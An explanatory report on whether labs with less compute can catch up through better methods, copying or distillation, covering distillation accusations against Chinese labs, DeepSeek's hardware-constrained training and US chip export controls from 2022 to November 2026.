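Epoch AI asked in April 2026 whether a lab could overcome a tenfold disadvantage in compute by inventing better methods, copying them or training on the leading lab's model outputs. Any of these can close the gap only if it helps the lab with less compute much more than the lab with more.

Inventing better methods probably doesn't make up for having fewer chips. A lab with few chips has a strong reason to try risky ideas that might save compute, and a failed training run wastes less compute because its runs are smaller. But richer labs can run more experiments and pay more for researchers. Google and OpenAI developed the Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models. This history suggests, but doesn't prove, that having more chips helps labs invent better methods, since the same companies also employed many of the best researchers.

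Copying is faster than inventing. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Other labs are more willing to put effort into something once they know it is possible.

Even if a follower learned every detail of a new model on the day of its release, a three-month training run would leave it three months behind. Followers also have to work out which details matter. MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying evidently hasn't removed the need for research. The leader can also learn from followers' papers, especially when the followers publish their models openly.

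Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, looks most useful to poorer labs. DeepSeek distilled R1, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, into smaller models built by Alibaba. A distilled model with 7 billion parameters scored 92.8% on a mathematics test, close to R1's 97.3%, but only 49.1% on a test of graduate-level science, where R1 scored 71.5%. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 33.8% on the science test. Distillation can therefore pass on a narrow skill cheaply, but a much smaller model loses broader ability.

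Evidence from wider sets of tests points to smaller savings. Olmo 3, an openly developed model, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth as much training text. Its developers combined distillation with other techniques, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's small models may have several times fewer parameters than the large models they were distilled from, and in one set of comparisons people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time. But the small models do noticeably worse on some tests, particularly those that require factual knowledge.

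Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation cuts the required compute several-fold, and that the three approaches together probably don't make up for a tenfold gap. If distillation saved a factor of four, the follower would still be short by a factor of 2.5. The follower would also depend on the leader continuing to release its best models, and distillation doesn't replace large-scale reinforcement learning. "Several-fold" is an informed guess because the savings were measured in different kinds of tests, and some of the measurements count text rather than compute.

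### The distillation dispute

American developers say that Chinese labs have used distillation on a large scale without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Just Security, an online forum on law and security, OpenAI told a committee of the US Congress that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect model outputs.

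In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). In September, several US agencies accused six Chinese companies of model distillation. Anthropic has attributed distillation campaigns to seven Chinese labs, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*.

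China's Ministry of Commerce called the US allegations groundless. It said that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times). Alibaba had not responded when Global Times asked about the June accusation. The newspaper instead quoted Tian Feng, a former head of an industry research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who saw the accusation as an attempt to hold back a competitor (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

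The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Anthropic agrees that distillation is a common and legitimate method, but it objects to fake accounts and to breaches of its terms and regional restrictions. Anthropic competes with the labs it accuses, and outsiders can't check its account records.

If the numbers are roughly right, the labs could have collected enough text to make a difference in training. At 1,000 tokens per exchange, 29 million exchanges would contain 29 billion tokens, while DeepSeek's R1 distillation needed only about 4 billion. But the number of exchanges doesn't show how much Claude's outputs improved the labs' models. EconoTimes notes that the disclosures also don't measure how important distillation is to Chinese AI as a whole.

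### Wider access and a moving frontier

A more efficient method lets labs with less compute reach a given capability, which Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) call the access effect. It also lets every lab reach a higher capability with the compute it already has, which they call the performance effect. The same method therefore spreads old capabilities to more developers and helps the leader reach new ones first.

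*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) illustrates the access effect. If methods improve threefold a year, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024, so a lab with 1,000 chips could then build it. But a lab that still had 10,000 chips could use the new methods too, and would have ten times the smaller lab's effective compute.

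The speed of progress therefore determines how long the follower's delay lasts. The table shows how many years a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute would take to match the leader's current model:

| Yearly improvement in methods | Follower's compute stays the same | Follower's compute doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 4.9 years | 2.0 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 10-fold | 1.0 year | 0.8 years |
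| 20-fold | 0.8 years | 0.6 years |

The calculation assumes that the follower gets each improvement as soon as it appears and benefits as much as the leader does. The delay would be longer if copying were slow or if the methods worked better at larger scale. The faster rates already include some copying and distillation, so adding those savings separately would count them twice.

None of these rates reduces the leader's advantage at the frontier, and the compute gap grows if the leader adds chips faster than the follower. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If the leader kept that pace and a follower's compute only doubled each year, a tenfold gap would become 25-fold after one year, even as the follower caught up with the leader's old model.

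A follower can still overtake the leader if it discovers a large improvement and keeps it secret, or if the leader uses its compute badly. But for many uses, last year's capability at a low price may be enough, and then the access effect matters more than the leader's advantage.

### When AI does the research

Labs already use coding agents to turn some of their compute into research labour. If agents did most of the research, chips and know-how would depend on each other much more. Better methods would let the same chips run more agents or more capable ones, and those agents might find still better methods.

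Whether this process speeds up depends partly on the returns to research, which economists write as r. Doubling the total research effort to date multiplies efficiency by 2^r. If r is 1.5, methods become 2.8 times as efficient, so a fixed stock of chips can run 2.8 times as many agents. If r is below 1, each round adds less than the one before and progress slows. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research, based on limited data.

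A shortage of chips could stop the process even if r is above 1, because agents need compute both to run and to test their ideas. In the version of Whitfill and Wu's model where labour and experiments are complements, a growing number of agents would end up waiting for experiments to finish. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* calls the evidence mixed, because nobody knows whether useful experiments must grow along with frontier training runs. Cunningham and colleagues add that human labour could become the bottleneck if agents can do only some parts of the research.

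The gains from better methods may also depend on scale. If past gains came largely from applying a few methods to ever larger training runs, adding research labour without adding training compute would achieve less than the usual models predict. Ho therefore considers an explosion of this kind less likely, but doesn't rule it out. Improvements in data may be easier to automate, because an agent can filter a dataset in many ways, train a small model on each version and keep the version that works best.

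Automating research wouldn't completely shut out a lab with few chips. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can run the finished model. A lab with access to a capable research agent could therefore make some progress without large training runs. But a lab with ten times the chips could run about ten times as many copies of the agent and test more of their ideas.

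There are few direct measurements of how far this has gone. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives one for contributors to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. They added code representing a very large amount of effort on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8% a year later. The increase suggests that AI was helping them substantially. But the data cover only one project, whose developers are likely to be unusually keen users of such tools, and adding a lot of code doesn't necessarily improve training methods.

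AI has also improved AI directly. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent, found changes that cut a language model's training time by 1%, according to Whitfill and Wu. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that the overall advantage frontier labs got from using their own models in research was "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", but expected that to change within a few years. If it does, the gap in capability could widen even if the gap in chips stays the same.

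## What did DeepSeek show about training with restricted chips?

DeepSeek came close to the best American models of 2024 using about 2,000 Nvidia H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China to comply with US export rules. It does arithmetic as fast as an H100, but data moves more slowly between chips. DeepSeek's engineers worked around the slow links and cut the amount of computation the model needed, but they still wanted more chips than they could get.

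DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that bought 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips in 2021, before any export restrictions, according to *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). Liang Wenfeng, who ran the fund, made DeepSeek a separate company in 2023. It released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, the following month. Nvidia's share price then fell by about 17%.

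### What the famous cost figures cover

Training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, according to DeepSeek's own *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million, though DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres rather than renting chips.

DeepSeek's reported chip-hours are believable. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Dividing that by the 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training gives 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second for each chip. That is about a third of the H800's rated speed at 16-bit precision, which is ordinary for a large run. Outsiders can confirm the model's size because DeepSeek published the model, but they have to take the number of tokens on trust, as Amodei points out in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*.

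DeepSeek did not reveal R1's cost until September 2025, when Guo, Yang and colleagues published a revised account in Nature, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the freely available version of the paper, reports that 512 H800s ran for 198 hours to train R1-Zero, an experimental first version, and for about 80 more to train R1. Creating training examples took another 5,000 chip-hours, bringing the total to 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000.

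DeepSeek's $294,000 covers only turning V3 into R1. By DeepSeek's accounting, V3 and R1 together cost about $5.9 million. News reports compared the $294,000 with a 2023 remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that "foundational model training" had cost "much more" than $100 million (CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*), but Altman was talking about training a model from scratch.

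Even that total leaves out most of the work. DeepSeek states that V3's figure excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, methods and data. It also excludes staff costs. V3 learned some of its reasoning from a model in the R1 series, and the 5,000 chip-hours listed for V3's post-training don't include training that model. R1's figure excludes the preparatory experiments, which DeepSeek ran on A100s with a 30-billion-parameter model.

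| Item | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Turning V3 into R1 | $0.3 million | DeepSeek, at $2 per chip-hour |
| Final training of V3 | $5.6 million | DeepSeek, at $2 per chip-hour |
| Buying V3's 2,048 chips | About $80 million | $40,000 per chip, including servers and network |
| Running all the company's servers | $944 million | Estimate by Patel and colleagues |
| Buying all the company's servers | $1.6 billion | Estimate by Patel and colleagues |

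Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis believe DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including around 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. The rest would mostly be H20s, a much slower model that Nvidia designed to comply with later export rules. The H800s and H100s alone could supply 175 million chip-hours a year, so V3's final training would have used less than 2% of a year's capacity. Its share of the capacity available for training is probably higher, because High-Flyer uses the same chips and some of them serve customers. SemiAnalysis sells its detailed chip data, so outsiders can't easily check these estimates. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* notes that estimates for the whole V3 project range from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million.

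### How the engineers saved compute

The largest saving came from the mixture-of-experts design. Most layers of V3 contain 256 small networks called experts, from which the model picks eight for each token, and one additional expert that processes every token. Each token therefore uses only about one-eighteenth of V3's parameters. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, DeepSeek's paper on its hardware, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) calculate that training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token.

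But this design needs fast links, because each token's data must travel to the chips that hold its experts. Nvidia had cut the speed of the links inside each eight-chip server from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second, and the network between servers was slower still. Without a workaround, V3's chips would have spent about as much time communicating as computing.

DeepSeek changed the model to suit the hardware. It spread the experts over eight servers and let each token use experts on at most four of them. A token's data crosses the slow network between servers once for each server it uses, and the faster links inside each server then carry it to the right chips. The four-server limit halves the worst-case network traffic.

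The engineers also wrote a schedule, DualPipe, that lets chips work on one batch of data while another is in transit. Their custom communication code uses the chip's low-level instructions and occupies up to 20 of the processing units on each chip, which can't do training arithmetic while the code is using them.

DeepSeek also saved time by doing most of V3's multiplication with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed and halves the memory needed. But rounding errors can build up. In one DeepSeek test, adding up 4,096 products on the H800 produced errors of up to nearly 2%. To limit such errors, DeepSeek moved the running total to more precise hardware after every 128 products, and scaled numbers in small blocks so that one extreme value didn't make the rest less accurate. In trial runs on two smaller models, training loss stayed within 0.25% of the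 16-bit result. The $5.6 million excludes research such as these trials.

Compressed attention memory mainly helps once a model is in use. A language model stores data about every earlier token in a conversation to avoid recomputing it. V3 compresses this data to about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. A conversation of 100,000 tokens therefore takes up about 7 gigabytes instead of 52, on a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The method also speeds up the practice attempts in reinforcement learning.

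Other labs were already using some of these techniques. Google used a mixture of experts for translation in 2020, and Mistral released one in late 2023, so V3's design was not a complete surprise, as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) observes. DeepSeek took the idea further, with V3 using less than 6% of its parameters for each token, compared with 28% for Mistral's model. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) notes that Alibaba's Qwen3, from 2025, is also a mixture of experts. Patel and colleagues say leading American labs had trained with 8-bit numbers for some time before V3, although no large open model had been trained that way.

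Compressed attention was more original, and Patel and colleagues report that it interested many leading American labs. They expected Western labs to copy DeepSeek's published work almost immediately. It is hard to establish how much the closed labs copied, because they rarely describe their designs. The communication code is also available to anyone, but it is less useful to a lab whose chips have full-speed links.

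### Did the export controls fail?

Patel and colleagues reject the conclusion, which many people drew in January 2025, that DeepSeek was so efficient that AI would no longer need ever more chips. China Money Network's *DeepSeek Pauses Funding Round After Viral Comments on US-China AI Competition* (2026) repeats a version of this view, presenting DeepSeek as proof that a company can build cutting-edge systems efficiently despite the restrictions. Epoch AI makes the more modest point that a shortage of compute pushes labs to be efficient.

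The communication code fits that account well, since Zhao and colleagues explain that they designed it around the H800's limits. The other methods fit it less well, because a mixture of experts, 8-bit arithmetic and compressed attention save money on any chip. DeepSeek would have had good reason to use them even with plenty of H100s.

Amodei argued in January 2025 that V3 was about as cheap as one should expect. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of capability fell about fourfold a year. He also judged V3 to be worse than the leading American models of a year earlier, by the equivalent of about a twofold difference in compute. On that trend, a model of V3's quality should have cost about an eighth as much as those models (4 × 2). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of those models, cost "a few $10M's" to train. V3 was about five times cheaper if that means $30 million, and about nine times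 cheaper if it means $50 million.

Amodei's conclusion depends on the guess of a fourfold rate. At the threefold rate that researchers often use, the expected saving is sixfold, and V3 still looks in line with the trend. At the 1.6-fold rate from small-scale experiments, the expected saving is only about threefold, and V3 would be well ahead of the trend. Amodei also runs a competitor of DeepSeek and supports stricter controls, though he credited DeepSeek's engineers with real innovations.

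R1 impressed him less, because reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, so for a short time several companies could catch up with OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI guesses that o1 took ten times as much training compute as R1. R1 came out about four months after OpenAI announced o1 and got similar results on reasoning tests. But Patel and colleagues criticize DeepSeek for leaving out tests on which R1 didn't lead, and open models took about twice that long to match o1 on Cloutier and colleagues' wider set of tests.

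Amodei wrote that DeepSeek was not "substantially more resource-constrained" than American companies at the time, since its reported 50,000 chips were within a factor of two or three of what those companies had. But he expected the best models of 2026 and 2027 to need millions of chips, and thought well-enforced controls could keep China from getting that many. He therefore saw chips as a future limit, and the results from V3 could neither confirm nor refute that.

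In a July 2024 interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, Liang said that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. High-Flyer was then paying for everything, and DeepSeek had no plans to seek outside investors.

DeepSeek's hardware paper supports him. The network built for V3 could connect up to 16,384 chips, eight times as many as the engineers installed. Zhao and colleagues blame "policy and regulatory constraints" for the difference. This doesn't contradict the estimate of 50,000 chips. Patel and colleagues think DeepSeek's chips are spread over several sites, and most may be the slower H20s. A company can't easily use scattered chips of different types for one large run.

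### DeepSeek since R1

Liang's statement about money soon stopped being true. DeepSeek raised more than $7 billion in its first outside funding round, which closed in June 2026, and Liang put in a controlling share (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). In July it suspended a second round after remarks attributed to Liang about China's reliance on Nvidia and its gap with American AI spread online (Stanciuc, 2026, *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral*). Bloomberg could not confirm that the remarks were genuine.

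The second round went ahead in October and raised nearly $16 billion, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. Bi's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of that report, says DeepSeek doubled its target partway through because high-end Nvidia chips kept getting more expensive and because it wanted a reserve in case the AI boom turned out to be a bubble. The investors included the Chinese processor maker SMIC and the Chinese memory maker CXMT.

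The two rounds brought in about $23 billion. At its rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would spend that much on compute in about seven months. DeepSeek now needs far more money than a hedge fund can provide, partly because scarce chips cost more. The money doesn't seem to have solved its compute shortage. In October, *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) said that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs".

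They expect it to rely mainly on Huawei's Ascend chips by 2028, or even 2027. The change began with inference. On 30 September, DeepSeek released versions of its low-level software for Ascend, and on 1 December it published the system it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on those chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). DeepSeek says its own service has shown that Ascend can handle inference to the highest standard (Chu, *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, in the state newspaper Global Times, 2026).

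Training is harder. The Shenzhen government announced in June that a Huawei-led team had post-trained a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters on about 1,000 Ascend 910C chips (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). In DeepSeek's tests, a 910C reached about 60% of an H100's performance, so the cluster was equivalent to roughly 600 H100s. That is close to the 512 H800s used for R1, but far fewer than pre-training a frontier model takes. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, wrote at the time that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training.

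Much of the difficulty is in the software. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that developers find Huawei's programming tools badly documented, unstable and prone to frequent crashes. A crash during inference interrupts a few answers, but in a large training run it can stop thousands of chips at once.

A real test may come in 2027. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) cites a Chinese financial newspaper's report that DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips. Li's *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026) names the newer Ascend 950 as the main training chip. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed this, and a similar 2025 rumour about a model called R2 was never confirmed.

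DeepSeek has stayed behind the frontier. Amodei judged V3 to be close to American models seven to ten months older. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that the lag of open models, including DeepSeek's, had stayed roughly constant even though the gap in training compute had grown somewhat. Amodei, like Patel and colleagues, had expected catching up to get harder once labs spent heavily on reinforcement learning, but by that spring it had not clearly become harder.

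### What one company can and can't show

The case is most informative about know-how. DeepSeek had enough to train V3 for a fraction of what American labs had spent a year earlier, so a lack of skill did not hold the company back. The same can't be assumed of other Chinese developers, because DeepSeek became famous by succeeding and reportedly offered some recruits more than $1.3 million.

In 2024, DeepSeek looked like Quota in the simple model at the start, with money it couldn't turn into chips. By late 2026, it was short of chips and also needed outside money, because the chips it could get kept getting more expensive. Investors supplied that money readily, but DeepSeek was China's best-known lab, and other labs may find it harder to raise.

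V3 is less informative about export controls than the headlines suggested, because the H800 was only mildly restricted. Software can largely compensate for slow connections between chips, but it can't make up for less computing power per chip or for having fewer chips.

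## What have US export controls restricted since 2022?

DeepSeek could buy H800s legally because the first US chip controls, in October 2022, covered only chips that were both powerful and quick at exchanging data. Later rules closed that gap, restricted the sale of fast memory and, in November 2026, began to limit how much computing power Chinese companies can rent abroad. Since January 2026, however, the US government has been willing to consider selling China the H200, which does arithmetic as fast as the H800 and has faster memory and links.

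### October 2022: a limit with two conditions

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, released the first rule on 7 October 2022. According to a later BIS summary, the rule covered advanced chips, computers containing them, some chipmaking equipment, and some activities of American people and companies.

A chip needed a licence for China only if it could both move data in and out at 600 gigabytes a second or more and had a "total processing performance" (TPP) of at least 4,800, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026).

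TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so it met both conditions. Because TPP multiplies speed by the number of bits, a chip that works twice as fast on numbers half as long gets the same score. If a chip can work at several precisions, its TPP is the highest result.

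Nvidia responded by slowing the links between chips. The A800 and H800 exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second, which put them outside the rule regardless of their processing speed. The H800's total processing performance (TPP) was more than three times the limit.

The equipment controls had a different gap, because Dutch and Japanese companies make some of the most important chipmaking machines and their governments did not add comparable restrictions until 2023.

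### October 2023: new thresholds and a test of ownership

In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the condition on links between chips. Under its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect that November, a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 was enough by itself to restrict a data-centre chip, so the H800 needed a licence too.

The new rule also used performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without this measure, a company could have replaced one large chip with several small ones, each below the TPP limit. The rule required a licence for chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, and for chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

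Nvidia designed the H20 to fit just below these limits. Its TPP is 2,368, and its processor covers about 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2.9. The rule set no limit on how fast a chip could read its memory, and the H20's memory was faster than the H800's.

BIS also began to restrict sales based on who owned the buyer. A seller needed a licence to supply any company that was headquartered in China or had an ultimate parent headquartered there, even if the chips were going to Singapore. The same applied to Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo, which the regulations call Country Group D:5.

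But a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in someone else's data centre in Singapore. BIS had concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

### Five chips compared

The table gives Nvidia's published peak figures for five chips. B300 is the most powerful Blackwell chip that Del Sozzo and colleagues studied.

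| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Links to other chips (GB/s) | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,039 | 600 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 3,350 | 400 | Allowed until late 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 900 | Allowed until April 2025, then by licence |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | 900 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| B300 | 56,000 | 8,000 | 1,800 | BIS presumes it will refuse |

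TPP exaggerates the B300's advantage over the H200 for some work, because the B300's score comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which is useful mainly for running models. At 8 bits, the precision DeepSeek used for most of V3's training, the B300 scores 36,000, so it is about 2.3 times as fast as the H200 rather than 3.5 times.

Pre-training depends most on computing power, because the chip processes thousands of tokens together and so uses each parameter many times after reading it from memory once. The H20 does 8-bit arithmetic at 15% of the H800's speed, so DeepSeek would have needed about 13,700 H20s instead of 2,048 H800s to train V3 in the same time at the same utilisation. The speed of the links between chips matters next, although DeepSeek showed that software can partly make up for slow links.

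For inference, memory bandwidth often matters more than arithmetic speed. A chip has to read the model's parameters again for every token it generates. For a model with 70 billion parameters stored as 8-bit numbers, that is 70 gigabytes per token. An H20 can therefore generate at most 57 tokens a second for one user, and an H800 at most 48. The arithmetic takes about 140 billion operations per token, which even the H20 could do 2,000 times a second.

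Serving many users together changes this, because the chip can read the parameters once for all of them. In the same example, arithmetic becomes the limit at about 37 simultaneous users on an H20 and about 295 on an H800. The H20 is still a good inference chip, particularly for long conversations, because it has to read each user's stored conversation separately.

Reinforcement learning falls between the two because the model spends much of its training time generating practice answers. A rule based on TPP therefore restricts pre-training most, and it has come to limit training less fully as labs have moved compute into reinforcement learning.

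### Memory, and a worldwide system that never started

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its controls on finished chips to one of their main components, high-bandwidth memory (HBM). *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricted HBM with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of the memory's area, and tightened the limits on chipmaking equipment. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the HBM limit generally allows HBM2, an eight-year-old standard, and restricts everything newer.

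Korean companies make most HBM, but the United States claims authority over foreign products that depend on American technology. The rule mainly affected Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei, which need HBM for their own processors. It did not apply to memory already packaged with a processor, so Nvidia could keep selling the H20, which has 96 gigabytes of HBM.

In January 2025, during the Biden administration's last days, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have extended licensing of advanced chips to the whole world. The law firm King & Spalding describes exceptions for small shipments and authorisations for trusted companies to build data centres abroad, subject to quotas and security standards. The rule would also have required a licence to export the weights (the trained parameters) of closed models that took more than 10²⁶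 operations to train, but not of models whose weights anyone can download.

Exporters had 120 days from publication to comply, according to the Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). In May 2025, just before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It didn't formally repeal the rule for another 18 months, which left exporters unsure which older requirements still applied.

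### The H20 ban and its reversal

Meanwhile, in April 2025, the government had restricted the H20 by a letter to Nvidia rather than by a published rule. The letter required a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth. This was the first time memory bandwidth could make a whole AI chip subject to the controls, and it closed the gap that had let Nvidia sell China a chip useful for inference. Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge, mainly for stock it could no longer sell.

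The ban lasted about three months. In July, Nvidia said the US government had promised to grant licences, and in August the company agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China. By then the Chinese government was discouraging companies from buying the chip, so Nvidia could no longer count on sales even with US permission.

### January 2026: the H200

In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved customers in China if 25% of the proceeds went to the United States. Trump called the payment a tariff, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

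BIS put the change into effect on 15 January with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Until then it had reviewed such applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning that it expected to refuse them. It now decides case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well within both limits, and AMD's competing MI325X only just fits. An exporter also has to certify that:

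- the chip is on sale in the United States, and exports will not delay American customers' orders or take factory capacity away from chips meant for them;
- shipments of that model to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of the computing power shipped to American customers since its launch;
- no military, intelligence or weapons user will get the chips or remote access to them;
- the buyer screens its own customers and keeps the site physically secure;
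- an independent American laboratory will test a sample from every shipment in the United States.

The exporter must also list any remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. If the buyer rents the chips out, nobody may share the weights of a model trained on them with users not named in the licence, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this could stop a developer that rents licensed H200s from publishing its model's weights, as DeepSeek does. BIS would find it hard to stop people from secretly transferring weights, since they are computer files.

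The volume cap could still allow China to buy a lot of computing power. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could send China up to 500,000, which together would have more than a quarter of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The cap applies to each chip model separately, so another qualifying chip would have its own allowance.

The rule does not include the 25% payment. But the new policy covers only exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to enter the country first, and customs officials could collect a tariff on them at that point.

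Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the policy change cut the TPP gap between the best chip available in the United States and the best available in China from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold, and the gap in TPP per dollar from 5.16-fold to 2.57-fold. These figures cover only what companies may sell. BIS can still refuse any licence, and Chinese customers may not want to buy.

The US kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites outside China and Macau, so a Chinese company had a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Shanghai than in Kuala Lumpur.

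### May 2026: foreign subsidiaries

That policy depended on the 2023 ownership test, whose status had become unclear. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the test to another part of the regulations, and BIS had then stopped enforcing that rule, so exporters asked whether they still needed a licence to supply a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary.

BIS answered on Sunday 31 May that they did. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) describes the guidance as a rare weekend release. The guidance let "bona fide" data centre operators keep using the chips they had until BIS said otherwise, but it didn't define "bona fide". Chinese companies could still rent chips from other companies' data centres.

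### November 2026: renting chips abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of that gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that came into force on 19 November. Interim final rules take effect before the public has commented.

Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use their chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP above 12 million, at one data centre or across several that work as a single system. Dividing by the TPP of each chip shows how many that allows:

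| Chip | Number that reaches 12 million TPP |
|---|---|
| H20 | 5,068 |
| A100 | 2,404 |
| H800 or H200 | 758 |
| B300 | 215 |

The 512 H800s that DeepSeek used for R1's reinforcement learning come to about 8 million TPP, so renting the same capacity abroad would not need a licence. The 2,048 used to train V3 come to 32 million, which is above the threshold. A developer could therefore do substantial post-training and research without a licence, but not a large pre-training run at one site. It could rent just under 12 million TPP at each of several unconnected data centres, but couldn't easily combine them for a single run.

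The rule also applies when a data centre changes its customers. For example, an operator that bought chips for European clients needs a licence before using them to supply Chinese companies above the threshold. Operators that did so before the rule was published have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS reviews these applications case by case. It is taking comments on the rule until 19 January, so the details could still change.

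Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt. American data centres also seem to fall outside the new requirement, because it covers chips exported or transferred abroad.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final user is. BIS considers the risk that chips will be diverted from these countries higher than normal. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if the exporter or other supplier files the required reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. The exemption favours American cloud companies over local ones, which must wait for licences.

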